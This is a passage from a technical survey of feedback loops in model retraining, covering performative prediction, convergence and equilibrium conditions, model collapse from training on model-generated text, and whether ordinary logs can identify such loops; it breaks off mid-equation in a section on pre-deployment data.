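The running example takes a and b as given. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) instead studies a learner that chooses its parameters to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly a model fits a data point. A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely.

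Let θ now stand for all of a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that result from deploying the model. D(θ) is the distribution under an intervention that sets the parameters to θ. Retraining replaces θ with G(θ), the parameters that have the lowest average loss on data from D(θ). A model is performatively stable if G(θ) = θ, meaning that its parameters already minimise the average loss on the data its deployment produces. For a learner that minimises a loss, this is the equilibrium of the retraining loop.

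Three quantities determine whether retraining is certain to converge. The sensitivity ε limits how much the data respond to the model:

W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖ for any two models θ and φ

W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a data point moves by some distance, the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to the parameters) changes by at most the smoothness β times that distance. The loss is γ-strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as steeply as the parabola (γ/2)x² in every direction, which gives it a single minimum.

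Perdomo et al. prove that if ε < γ/β, there is exactly one performatively stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round of retraining multiplies the current model's distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, give a short proof. Suppose that a developer deploys θ in one case and φ in another, and retrains in both. Consider the gradient of the average loss at G(φ). On data from D(φ) this gradient is zero, because G(φ) is the minimum there. On data from D(θ) the minimum is at G(θ) instead, and strong convexity implies that the gradient at G(φ) is at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖. But the two datasets differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, so smoothness implies that the gradients differ by at most βε‖θ − φ‖. Therefore

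γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ βε‖θ − φ‖

Dividing by γ shows that retraining is a contraction if εβ/γ < 1. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it then has exactly one fixed point, and repeated retraining converges to that point.

For a simple learner, this condition is the same as the one for the running example. Suppose the learner picks a number θ to minimise the average of (z − θ)² + λθ², where the data z have mean bθₜ₋₁ + w and λ sets the penalty on large values. The best choice is the mean of the data divided by 1 + λ, so a = 1/(1 + λ) and u = 0. If deployment shifts the data without changing the shape of their distribution, then ε = |b|. The loss has β = 2 and γ = 2(1 + λ), so β/γ = a and εβ/γ = |ab|, the absolute value of the loop gain.

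Perdomo and colleagues also show that if any one of the three assumptions fails, retraining may not converge. In one of their counterexamples, θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is yθ, which is linear in θ and so not strongly convex. The best response is −1 to any positive θ and 1 to any negative θ, so retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. A particular system may still converge without meeting the assumptions, but the theorem does not cover language models, because the losses of large neural networks are generally not strongly convex.

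The theorem also assumes unlimited data. With finite samples, each round adds new sampling error. Perdomo et al. then require ε < γ/(2β), and prove only that the models will, with high probability, reach a small region around the stable point and stay there. The sample size in their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the data.

A stable model need not be performatively optimal, that is, have the lowest possible loss on the data its own deployment produces. In another example from Perdomo et al., a feature x is 1 or −1, the model predicts that a coin will land heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. Under squared loss, the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

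If μ = ε = 0.2, the stable model has θ = 0.25. For x = 1 it predicts heads with probability 0.75, and 75% of the coins land heads. The optimal model has θ = 0.333 and predicts 0.833, but only 76.7% land heads. Its average squared error is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions make the coins more one-sided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by changing the outcomes "steering", as opposed to "learning". Retraining on data from the optimal model would lower θ to 0.267, and further rounds would bring it toward 0.25.

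The gap between a stable and an optimal model is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, so the gap is small when the data respond only weakly to the model. Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can confirm stability with data from a single deployment, whereas confirming optimality means comparing the model with every alternative, each on the data its own deployment would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the developer never finds a reason to change a stable model in the data it produces.

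### Strong feedback

When the model's influence on the data is strong, the convergence condition of Perdomo and co-authors fails. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (July 2026) analyzes retraining in this case. Its main example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Each video's average watch time is w plus b times the prediction, where w is the part that does not depend on the model, such as the effect of the video's quality. If b is above 1, ordinary retraining diverges.

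A penalty λ on large predictions, like the one above, changes the update to

θₜ = (bθₜ₋₁ + w)/(1 + λ)

The loop gain is now b/(1 + λ), so retraining converges if and only if |b| < 1 + λ. A large enough penalty can therefore stabilise any amount of feedback. The limit is w/(1 + λ − b). For example, suppose b = 1.5, λ = 1, and two videos have w = 30 and w = 10. Their predictions settle at 60 and 20. A different penalty would scale both predictions by the same factor, so their ratio would still be 3 to 1, the ratio of their w values.

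If only the relative sizes of the predictions matter, the developer can instead rescale them to the same overall size after every round. Suppose nine-tenths of the outcome comes from the model's influence and one-tenth from quality. If we treat the predictions and the quality scores as vectors, the direction of the predictions then approaches that of the quality scores, and the tangent of half the angle between them is multiplied by at most 0.9 each round. If the angle starts at 90 degrees, it is at most about 11 degrees after 22 rounds.

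These results suggest that, when every item gets equal feedback, retraining eventually ranks items by their quality even if the model's influence dominates. The paper also analyses feedback that differs between items, which can change the ranking. For example, with no penalty, an item with w = 12 and b = 0.2 settles at 15, while an item with w = 10 and b = 0.6 settles at 25.

If conditions stay constant, a developer can calculate the equilibrium from three successive models without waiting for convergence. The ratio of the second change to the first is the loop gain, g. In the running example, the first three rates are 49.2, 59.28 and 63.31. The changes are 10.08 and 4.03, so g = 0.4 and the equilibrium is 49.2 + 10.08/(1 − 0.4) = 66. However, the calculation is sensitive to one-off disturbances. If one raises the third rate by 2, the estimates become g = 0.6 and an equilibrium of about 74.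 The paper also notes that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback when conditions change between rounds.

For language models, the paper considers training on a mixture of human text and text from the latest model. If training reproduces the mixture exactly, each round multiplies the model's distance from the human distribution by that round's share of model text. The distance approaches zero even if the share of human text shrinks towards zero, as long as the human shares add up to infinity over all rounds. For example, the distance approaches zero if the human shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but only falls to half its initial value if they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

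### A corpus that keeps growing

The basic theory of performative prediction assumes that the data distribution depends only on the model currently deployed. On the web, it also depends on what came before, because old pages remain when new ones appear. Taori and Hashimoto model this accumulation. Training starts with n₀ human-labelled examples. Each round adds m new human-labelled examples and k examples labelled by the latest model, and the developer retrains on everything collected so far. The model affects only the labels, and the inputs, such as the photos people take, always come from the same distribution.

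They follow one statistic, such as the proportion of images that the model labels as female. The calibration error δ is the largest expected gap between this statistic in a model's outputs and in the data it learned from. They prove that, however many rounds pass, the expected gap between the model's outputs and the original human data is at most

((m + k)/m) × δ

provided that the calibration error does not grow as the dataset does.

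The proof tracks the bias of the corpus. Let Bₜ be a bound on that bias after round t, when the corpus contains nₜ examples. The older examples have a bias of at most Bₜ₋₁, the m new human examples have none, and the k new model examples have at most Bₜ₋₁ + δ. Averaging these gives

Bₜ = ((nₜ − m)/nₜ)Bₜ₋₁ + (k/nₜ)δ

Setting Bₜ equal to Bₜ₋₁ gives B = (k/m)δ, and the size of the corpus cancels out. The model then adds its own error of up to δ, so the total is at most (k/m + 1)δ, or ((m + k)/m)δ.

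The running example gives the same factor. Let a = 1 and b = α, and let h be the word's rate in human text, so that w = (1 − α)h. The equilibrium is then

θ = (w + u)/(1 − α) = h + u/(1 − α)

The model's share of the new data is α = k/(m + k), so the factor 1/(1 − α) equals (m + k)/m. The loop multiplies the training error u, which takes the place of the calibration error, by this factor. If half of the new data comes from the model, the error doubles, and if four-fifths does, it grows fivefold. Keeping the old data slows the approach to equilibrium but does not move the equilibrium.

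Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound in three experiments. In the first, they trained an image classifier on small synthetic images, half of which showed dogs. They started with 50,000 images and added 5,000 per round for 90 rounds. When the classifier labelled 80% of the new images, the proportion it classified as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points. When it labelled 50%, the proportion rose by 0.3 points. Both results were below the bound. Accuracy also improved, by 1.6% and 2.4% respectively, because the dataset was growing.

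The bound was loose partly because the calibration error fell as the dataset grew. When Taori and Hashimoto trained each new model on a random 50,000 of the available images, the bias grew more and came closer to the bound.

The second experiment used imSitu, an image dataset used to train models to identify an activity and the people and objects involved. In the activities that Taori and Hashimoto examined, about 70% of the people were women, but the first model labelled 90% as women. They started with 20,000 images and again added 5,000 per round. After 16 rounds, the proportion labelled as women was 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new images and 95% when it labelled 50%. In activities where most of the people were men, that proportion fell below 10%.

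The linear formula fails when h = 70, u = 20 and α = 0.5, because it gives an equilibrium of 110% and a proportion cannot exceed 100%. The actual training error must shrink as the proportion approaches 100%, so the labels end up nearly uniform.

In the third experiment, the small version of the language model GPT-2 completed sentences, some of them offensive. It wrote 80% of the 5,000 new examples in each of 13 rounds. Taori and Hashimoto compared nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the more likely candidates, with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation as a whole. With nucleus sampling, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the bound.

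The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with nucleus sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. Since 23% of the original sentences were toxic, feedback with beam search moved the model further from the human data by making it less toxic.

Taori and Hashimoto attribute the excess of quotation marks to beam search, which is not guaranteed to be calibrated. They also estimated δ from the first model alone, which can understate it. The running example suggests that a small departure from calibration could matter. The factor 1/(1 − α) assumes that a = 1, so at α = 0.8 it is 5. If the model exaggerates whatever is common in its corpus, so that a = 1.1, the factor becomes 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3.

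To make beam search behave more like sampling, they trained the model for five times as long, so that it overfitted its training data. Earlier research had found that image classifiers reproduce the label proportions in their training data when they fit it perfectly, even though they always choose the most likely label. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. But the model became much worse at predicting new text, and 25% of the five-word sequences it generated appeared in its training data, up from 11%.

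None of these experiments ran long enough to reach equilibrium. If δ stayed constant, the recursion above implies that after 90 rounds the corpus in the image classifier experiment would have moved only about 36% of the way to equilibrium at a model share of 80%, and 68% at a share of 50%. The small changes in that experiment are therefore good evidence that bias can grow slowly, but weaker evidence about the level at which it would stop growing.

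## Where does the equilibrium assumption fail for learned systems?

The equilibrium of a cyclic model describes retraining only if successive models approach a single state and come close to it before the equations change. A feedback loop can fail to meet these conditions in several ways, some of which are hard to detect using only the data the loop produces.

### Several equilibria

Suppose a model tags photos that could equally show a doctor or a nurse. People label 45% of them "doctor", and the model supplies a share α = 0.24 of all labels. Like one of the taggers that Taori and Hashimoto describe, the model always outputs the more common label in its corpus.

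If the model outputs "nurse", the proportion of "doctor" labels in the corpus is 0.76 × 0.45 = 0.342. This is below one half, so the next model outputs "nurse" again. If the model outputs "doctor", the proportion is 0.342 + 0.24 = 0.582, and the next model outputs "doctor" again. Both corpora are equilibria of the same equations with the same human labels.

Which of the two equilibria the series reaches depends on its history. A series that starts from human labels alone ends at 0.342, because its starting proportion of 45% is below one half. But if the developer even once adds an outside dataset that pushes the proportion above one half, the series moves to 0.582 and stays there after the dataset is removed.

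The same thing happens when human labelling changes temporarily. If the system starts at the lower equilibrium and the proportion of photos that people label "doctor" rises slowly, the model keeps outputting "nurse" until that proportion passes 0.658, where 0.76 × 0.658 ≈ 0.5. The proportion of "doctor" labels in the corpus then jumps from 0.50 to 0.74. If people go back to labelling 45% of the photos "doctor", the corpus proportion falls only to 0.582, and it does not return to the lower equilibrium until the human proportion drops below 0.342.

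A developer could easily miss this feedback because the loop gain is zero at either equilibrium. A small change in the corpus there does not change which label is more common, so a = 0. Yet the loop has moved the corpus 0.108 below the human proportion at one equilibrium and 0.132 above it at the other.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) finds many equilibria in a system where people choose among a model's outputs. In each round the model generates several outputs, a user picks one, and the next model learns from the picks. Users are more likely to pick outputs whose features match their preferences, and their preferences drift towards the average features of what the model produces.

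To see why this locks in a winner, suppose there are two items, A and B, and users see two candidates at a time, picking A 60% of the time when they see both. If A starts with half of the model's output, its share rises to 55%, 60% and 65% in the next three rounds, and eventually to 100%. The preferred item always wins if preferences are fixed, but any item with a large enough head start can win if preferences follow the model. Wei and colleagues prove that a system of n items trained only on users' picks has an equilibrium for each item, in which the model produces only that item and users prefer it. Their proof that the system is drawn to such an equilibrium covers only cases where the item already makes up more than half of the output and preferences are already close to its features.

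If enough of the training data comes from a fixed reference distribution, the system has one equilibrium and approaches it from any starting point. The proof bounds the factor by which one round of picking and retraining can enlarge a difference between two models. Because this bound is always above 6, the proof guarantees convergence only when users' picks make up less than a sixth of the training data. The bound covers the worst case, so the system may still converge with a much larger share of picks.

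### An equilibrium that retraining moves away from

Retraining does not converge to an equilibrium, even a unique one, if the loop gain is above 1 or below −1. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) uses cyclic SCMs to study systems of interacting agents, such as power markets. One example is part of a power grid with a feedback parameter, here called k. The determinant of I − B is 1 + 2k, which is never zero for positive k, so the equations have exactly one solution. But the largest eigenvalue of B has size √(2k), which exceeds 1 when k is above ½. Repeatedly applying the equations then leads away from the solution.

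The running example has the same determinant and the same eigenvalue size when g = −2k. A negative gain arises when a developer overcorrects. Suppose human writers use a word 24 times per million words, the model writes 80% of the corpus, and the developer wants the model to match the human rate. For every occurrence by which the corpus exceeds 24, the developer tunes the next model to be 1.8 below 24:

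c = 0.8θ + 4.8

θ = 24 − 1.8(c − 24)

The only solution is c = θ = 24, which is the rate the developer wants. But g = −1.44, so k = 0.72. If the first model's rate is 25, its successors' rates are 22.6, 26.1, 21.0 and 28.3. In the ninth round the rule gives a negative rate, so the model stops using the word. After that, the rate alternates between 0 and 58.6.

Dadgostari and Nazemi say that the equilibrium distribution is valid even though the iteration diverges. This is right if the iteration is only a way to compute the solution, because one can invert the matrix instead. Market participants might also reach the equilibrium another way, such as by working it out in advance. In retraining, however, the iteration is the sequence of deployed models, so if it diverges, the solution describes none of them.

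In this example, the developer can fix the problem by making only half the change given by the rule. Each round then multiplies the deviation by 0.5 − 0.72 = −0.22, and the rate settles at 24. Smaller steps do not help if the gain is above 1, because a deviation then grows in the same direction at any step size.

### Several models retraining at once

With several developers, the whole system can be unstable even when each developer's own loop looks stable. Suppose four firms train on a shared corpus, each firm's model writes 20% of it, and each model exaggerates what it learns by a factor of a = 1.3. An error in the corpus enters all four models, which together return 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times the error, so it grows by 4% per round. The gain through any one firm's own text is only 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26, so a firm that checked only its own loop would expect errors to shrink quickly.

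*The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) models retraining in which all learners simultaneously switch to the models that best fit the data they jointly produced. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) proves that two generative models that learn from each other's outputs have a single stable point if real data makes up a large enough share of each one's training data.

The behaviour can be worse than steady growth. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study several predictors that forecast one outcome from the same features. Each predictor gives the features non-negative weights that sum to 1. The more weight predictors put on a feature, the less the outcome rises with it. This can happen in traffic, where drivers avoid a road because a forecast says it will be congested. The collective influence L is the total strength of this effect across all predictors.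 In each round, every predictor adjusts its weights by an amount that depends on the error and a learning rate η.

If no feature is redundant, there is exactly one stable point, which also has the lowest total loss. Under some technical conditions, the predictors converge to it if their learning rates are small enough. But Piliouras and Yu prove that with two features and any fixed learning rate, the system becomes chaotic once L is large enough. Chaos here means that there are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close but never stay close. Since L grows with the number of predictors, adding predictors can produce chaos however small their fixed learning rates are.

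In their simulation, the stable weight on the first of two features is 0.7. If p is the current weight, each round multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by

exp(−20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7))

With L = 14 and η = 0.05, a predictor that starts at 0.20 moves to 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47 over the next five rounds. After nine rounds it is at 0.59, while a predictor that starts at 0.21 is at 0.45. Piliouras and Yu found similar behaviour when the predictors estimated their errors from small samples.

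When the weight is close to 0.7, each round multiplies its deviation from 0.7 by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), which is −2.15 at η = 0.05 and L = 14. The weight can settle only if this factor is above −1. That requires L below about 8.5 if η stays at 0.05, or η below about 0.032 if L stays at 14.

The running example cannot become chaotic if its gain is positive, even if the responses are nonlinear. As long as a higher rate in one model always leads to a higher rate in the next, successive rates either keep rising or keep falling. Chaos is therefore a more realistic worry for traffic forecasts and trading models than for the frequency of a word.

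### No anchor

When a = b = 1 and w = u = 0, every rate is an equilibrium, so the loop stays at the first model's rate, θ₀, whatever that is. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* describes the same case for its idealised language model, which does not change when it trains only on its own output.

An SCM cannot represent this system correctly. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) proves a similar result for a chemical reaction in which an enzyme binds to another molecule to form a complex, then is released when the complex turns into a product. The total amount of enzyme, free and bound, stays constant, and the equilibrium depends on it. But this total does not appear in the equations obtained by setting the rates of change to zero.

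The proof holds all variables but one fixed. The remaining variable then settles at a value determined by the others, and this relationship determines its equation in the SCM. Repeating this for each variable gives all the equations. Together they have many solutions, and they do not include the initial amounts needed to select the right one.

The same argument applies to the loop with no anchor. If a developer holds the corpus's rate at 20, the model's rate becomes 20, so the model's equation must be θ = c. If the developer instead holds the model's rate at 20, the corpus's rate becomes 20, so the corpus's equation must be c = θ. An SCM has only one equation per variable, so it cannot also encode that both rates equal θ₀ when nobody intervenes. Replacing θ = c with θ = θ₀ would give the right rates without an intervention, but the wrong model rate when the developer holds the corpus's rate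 at 20.

Blom and colleagues therefore propose causal constraints models. Such a model is a list of equations, each with a list of the interventions under which it still holds. An equation does not have to belong to a variable, and there can be more equations than variables. The loop needs three:

| Constraint | Holds unless somebody sets |
|---|---|
| θ = c | θ |
| c = θ | c |
| θ = θ₀ | θ or c |

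Without an intervention, both rates equal θ₀. If somebody sets c = 20, the last two constraints drop out, and the first gives θ = 20. When the intervention ends, the system starts from its new state, so θ₀ is now 20 and both rates stay at 20. In a loop with a gain below 1, they would return to their old values.

Causal constraints models can also represent a system that never settles. In the standard predator-prey model, a certain combination of the two populations stays constant over time. Adding this as a constraint contradicts the equilibrium equations unless the populations start at equilibrium. If they start elsewhere, the causal constraints model correctly has no solution, whereas an SCM would still give the equilibrium.

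Blom and colleagues prove that every system of differential equations with a unique path from each starting point has a causal constraints model that gives its equilibria under every intervention. However, the model in their general proof lists where the system ends up for each set of variables held fixed, so writing it down requires already understanding the dynamics. Causal constraints models also lack the intuitive graphs that make SCMs convenient.

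### Sampling without new human data

A real model without an anchor does not stay exactly where it started, because it learns from a finite sample. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) analyses a model that equals the empirical distribution of N samples. Each sample comes from an outside source with a fixed probability and otherwise from the previous model.

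If no outside data is added, the expected frequency of every item stays the same from round to round, but the actual frequencies drift randomly. Once an item disappears from a sample, no later model can produce it. Borkar proves that the model eventually produces only one item, and that chance determines which one. Because expected frequencies do not change, an item that starts with 20% of the output has a 20% chance of being the last one left.

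This can take a long time. The probability that two random outputs differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each round, so with N = 1,000 it takes about 693 rounds to halve. Rare items are lost much sooner. An item expected to appear once in the sample has about a 37% chance of not appearing, and if it doesn't appear, it is lost permanently.

If any fixed share of the samples comes from outside, the model does not collapse. Its frequencies keep fluctuating, but their long-run averages match the source's frequencies. Borkar calls this "degeneration" because the frequencies are noisier than in samples from the source alone. For a large N and an outside share r, the variance of an item's frequency is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − (1 − r)²), which is 1.33 if half of the samples come from outside and about 50 if 1% do. This is the earlier formula for fresh disturbances with g = 1 − r. The equilibrium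 is a distribution over models rather than one model, and Borkar's theorem does not rule out several such distributions.

A loop can also be only partly anchored. Suppose two items have identical features in the system that Wei and colleagues study. Users have no reason to prefer either, so without reference data any split of the output between the two can be an equilibrium.

### Slow convergence

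When developers keep old data, a loop can have a single attracting equilibrium and still be far from it for a very long time. Let N be the size of the corpus, and suppose that new text arrives with a model share α. Human text has the rate h, and the model's rate is c + u because a = 1. If developers retrain often, adding a small amount dN of text changes the total number of occurrences, Nc, by

d(Nc) = (α(c + u) + (1 − α)h) dN

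The left side equals N dc + c dN. Subtracting c dN from both sides gives

N dc/dN = −(1 − α)(c − c*), where c* = h + αu/(1 − α)

Here c* is the equilibrium. The solution is

c − c* = (c₀ − c*)(N/N₀)^−(1 − α)

where c₀ and N₀ are the initial rate and size. The distance to equilibrium shrinks as a power of the size of the corpus, and the exponent is the human share of new text. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* proves the corresponding result for retraining in separate rounds with constant additions.

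| | α = 0.24 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance left after tenfold growth | 17% | 63% |
| Growth that halves the distance | 2.5-fold | 32-fold |
| Growth that leaves 10% of it | 21-fold | 100,000-fold |

This explains the slow drift in the image-classifier experiment by Taori and Hashimoto, in which the data grew tenfold.

Slow convergence is easy to mistake for stability. Let h = 24, u = 5 and α = 0.8, so the corpus has an equilibrium rate of 44. If the corpus starts at the human rate of 24, its rate is 31.4 after the corpus has grown tenfold. If the next round adds 1% more text, the rate rises by only about 0.03. A developer who looked at the last few rounds could conclude that the rate had settled at 31, when it was still less than halfway from 24 to 44.

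Before a system reaches equilibrium, an equilibrium model can be wrong about whether one variable affects another. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) discusses a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain. Widening the drain increases the outflow at first. The water level then falls until the outflow equals the inflow again, so at equilibrium the width of the drain has no effect on the outflow. Someone who measured the outflow soon after the change would find a clear effect.

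### Mechanisms that change between rounds

So far a, b, w and u have stayed the same, but developers rarely train two models in the same way. A new architecture or training procedure changes a, and new fine-tuning data changes u. A better filter for model text lowers b and raises w. People's writing changes too, partly in response to models. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which writing assistants changed the tone and vocabulary of people's texts, and biased assistants shifted users' opinions on the topics they wrote about.

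A loop that switches between mechanisms can be unstable even if each mechanism would be stable on its own. Suppose that in odd rounds firm A trains on firm B's text and doubles any deviation in it, while B trains only on human text. In even rounds they swap roles. If either arrangement were permanent, every deviation would disappear within two rounds. When they alternate, a deviation of 1 in B's model becomes 2 in A's, then 4 in B's and 8 in A's. The convergence proof in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* excludes such cases by requiring every round to shrink all deviations by at least some fixed factor.

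Human adaptation deserves particular attention because human text is what normally anchors the loop. Suppose that in each round people's own rate h moves a fifth of the way towards the model's rate:

θₜ = 0.24θₜ₋₁ + 0.76hₜ₋₁ + u

hₜ = 0.2θₜ₋₁ + 0.8hₜ₋₁

If u = 0, the quantity θ + 3.8h never changes. A model that starts at 34 and people who start at 24 both end up at 26.1, so the first model permanently changes how people write. If u = 7.6, both rates rise by about 1.6 per round forever, whereas the same values of α and u gave an equilibrium of 34 when human habits were fixed. This calculation assumes that nothing pulls people back to their old habits, which is surely too strong. But it shows that fresh human text may not stabilise the loop if its writers are changing too. In the theorem by Wei and colleagues, the reference data comes from a fixed distribution, and an archive of older text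 is closer to that than fresh text is.

In this example, the mechanism appeared to change because the causal model left out the variable h. With h included, the equations are fixed again. Adding a variable works for changes that the loop itself causes, but a new architecture or a change in company policy has to be modeled as an outside change.

### How much can be rescued?

One defence of equilibrium models is that they only need to hold locally. Dadgostari and Nazemi add to the causal model a rule that specifies which equilibrium the system is in. They prove that if the equations linearised around that equilibrium have a nonzero determinant, no other equilibrium is close by. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the equilibrium also moves smoothly when the equations change slightly.

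The local model handles multiple equilibria well when changes are small, because a developer can see which state the system is in. In the tagger example, an increase of 0.01 in the human proportion raises the corpus by 0.0076 in either state. But the local model can't be used to predict that the lower state ends at a human proportion of 0.658. A nonzero determinant also doesn't show that retraining approaches the equilibrium, as the example of the overcorrecting developer demonstrates.

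A second defence of the assumption is that the system stays close to a moving equilibrium. If each round multiplies deviations from equilibrium by g, and the equilibrium moves by d per round, the model ends up gd/(1 − g) behind it. For d = 3, the lag is 0.9 if g = 0.24, but 12 if g = 0.8. The defence is therefore reasonable for a weak loop in which each model trains mostly on recent data, but it fails when the corpus keeps all earlier data. For example, if each round's new text makes up 10% of the total and α = 0.24, then g = 1 − 0.1 × 0.76 = 0.924, and the lag is about 36.

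Stability may also be possible without a well-behaved retraining process. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) derives performative stability from low regret, without further conditions. A learner has low regret if its total loss over all rounds is at most slightly higher than that of the best single model in hindsight.

This helps with learners that adjust gradually. In the earlier counterexample, full retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, but a learner that takes small steps against the gradient approaches 0, which is stable. However, a developer who fully refits each model to the latest data does not necessarily have low regret. In the same example, such a developer loses ε per round, while any fixed model would have lost nothing on average over the same data.

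Dynamic SCMs do not require the system to come to rest. In *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2016), Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues let each variable stand for a whole path over time instead of a single value. Each equation gives a variable's long-run path as a function of its causes' paths, and an intervention can force a variable to follow a chosen path. For example, if someone pushes a weight on a spring back and forth at a steady rhythm, friction removes the effect of its starting position, and the weight ends up swinging in the same rhythm.

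The same idea applies to retraining in rounds. Suppose a developer alternates between two tuning datasets, so that u is d above its average in one round and d below it in the next. The model's rate then swings d/(1 + g) above and below its average. An ordinary SCM gives only the effect of a permanent increase of d in u, which would raise the rate by d/(1 − g). At g = 0.24 the two effects are 0.81d and 1.32d, so the loop dampens alternating changes and amplifies lasting ones.

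Dynamic SCMs can therefore model regular cycles and planned changes over time, but not systems whose long-run behaviour depends on where they started. The construction requires each variable to approach the same path from any starting point when all other variables are held to given paths. The 2016 version is also deterministic and includes no method for estimating the equations from data.

The remaining option is to unroll the loop into a chain, which covers all of these failures because it includes the starting state and allows the coefficients to change each round. Rubenstein, Bongers and their co-authors object that unrolled models of continuous processes have to divide time into artificial steps. That matters less here because retraining already happens in rounds, although pages reach the web continuously.

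With a chain, a developer can calculate how a change in today's model will affect the model a few rounds later. If the gains in the next three rounds are 0.24, 0.14 and 0.3, a change of 10 in today's model changes the model three rounds later by 10 × 0.24 × 0.14 × 0.3, or about 0.1. However, the developer has to know the gain of each round separately.

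## Can ordinary logs show that the loop exists?

A developer who needs the loop gain of each retraining round would look first at logged data, the records a company makes in normal operation without adding variation for measurement. The company that runs a model has its prompts and outputs, its checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights), and a record of the sources in each training mixture and their proportions. Outsiders can only download public snapshots of the web and the weights of open models, and prompt a closed model for as long as the company offers it.

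A developer can calculate θ and c for any word and any version from its logs. Sometimes the logs also show one link of the loop directly, because a company that trains on its own synthetic data knows that model text entered the corpus. But no log contains u or w, and calculating w as c − bθ requires knowing b.

### Three numbers and four unknowns

Suppose the developer has θ and c for a very large number of words, all with the same a and b. The two averages don't help, because the averages of u and w are also unknown and can take whatever values fit. That leaves the variances of θ and c and their covariance. If u and w are independent, with variances U and W, the solution of the two equations gives

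Var(θ) = (a²W + U)/(1 − g)²

Var(c) = (W + b²U)/(1 − g)²

Cov(θ, c) = (aW + bU)/(1 − g)²

These three equations have four unknowns (a, b, U and W). If a third firm's model affects both u and w, their covariance is a fifth unknown.

For example, a = 1, b = 0.5 and U = W = 1 give variances of 8 for θ and 5 for c, and a covariance of 6. So do three systems without a loop:

| System | a | b | U | W | Cov(u, w) |
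|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corpus affects model only | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 |
| Model affects corpus only | 0 | 0.75 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither affects the other | 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 6 |

If the disturbances are normally distributed, the averages, variances and covariance determine the whole distribution. The four systems then produce exactly the same data, and no number of additional words would tell them apart. (Other distributions can carry further information.)

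The systems do respond differently to interventions. If the developer kept all model text out of the corpus and w stayed the same, the variance of θ would fall from 8 to 2 in the system with the loop and stay at 8 in the other three.

Independence tests don't solve the problem, because σ-separation never implies that two variables in the same loop are independent. A correlation of zero doesn't rule out a loop either. If a developer tunes against the corpus so that a = −0.5, with b = 0.5 and U = W = 1, the two influences cancel and the covariance is zero.

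Estimating the strength of a loop can be hard even with experimental data. Mooij and Heskes (2013), in *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data*, analysed measurements of 11 compounds in thousands of human immune cells, some of them treated with chemicals that activate or inhibit particular compounds. They assumed no confounders. Their estimates of the coefficients were very robust when they ruled out cycles but often unreliable when they allowed them, although the set of arrows was much more stable than the coefficients. They conclude that qualitative predictions about new interventions seem possible, but that quantitative predictions from these data would be unreliable.

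### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski studied a similar difficulty in the social sciences, where people in the same group tend to behave alike. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously. An observer who knew nothing about optics could not tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both. These possibilities correspond to the table's three systems without a loop.

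The algebra is also similar. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, analyses models in which each person's behaviour depends on the average behaviour of a group. For instance, suppose a pupil's test score y depends on the school's average score m and on the school's spending per pupil z:

y = βm + γz + error

If the errors average out within each school, then m = βm + γz, so m = γz/(1 − β). Substituting this into the first equation gives

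y = γz/(1 − β) + error

The data therefore determine only the ratio γ/(1 − β). The scores would be the same if each unit of spending raised them by 2 points and pupils did not influence each other, or if spending had a direct effect of 1 point and β = 0.5, so that the pupils' influence on each other doubled it. Manski also considers the opposite extreme, in which z differs between pupils but has the same average in every school. All schools then have the same average score, and β is again not identifiable.

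Many firms training on one shared web are in much the same position as the pupils. If every model's rate depends on the models' average rate and on a common human rate, a strong response to human writing looks the same as a weaker one amplified by feedback.

### Data from before deployment

Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves that data from before a model's deployment fit every possible strength of feedback. The setting is a financial market, where traders act on forecasts and their trades move the prices. The next outcome is

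Y = μ + βA + ε

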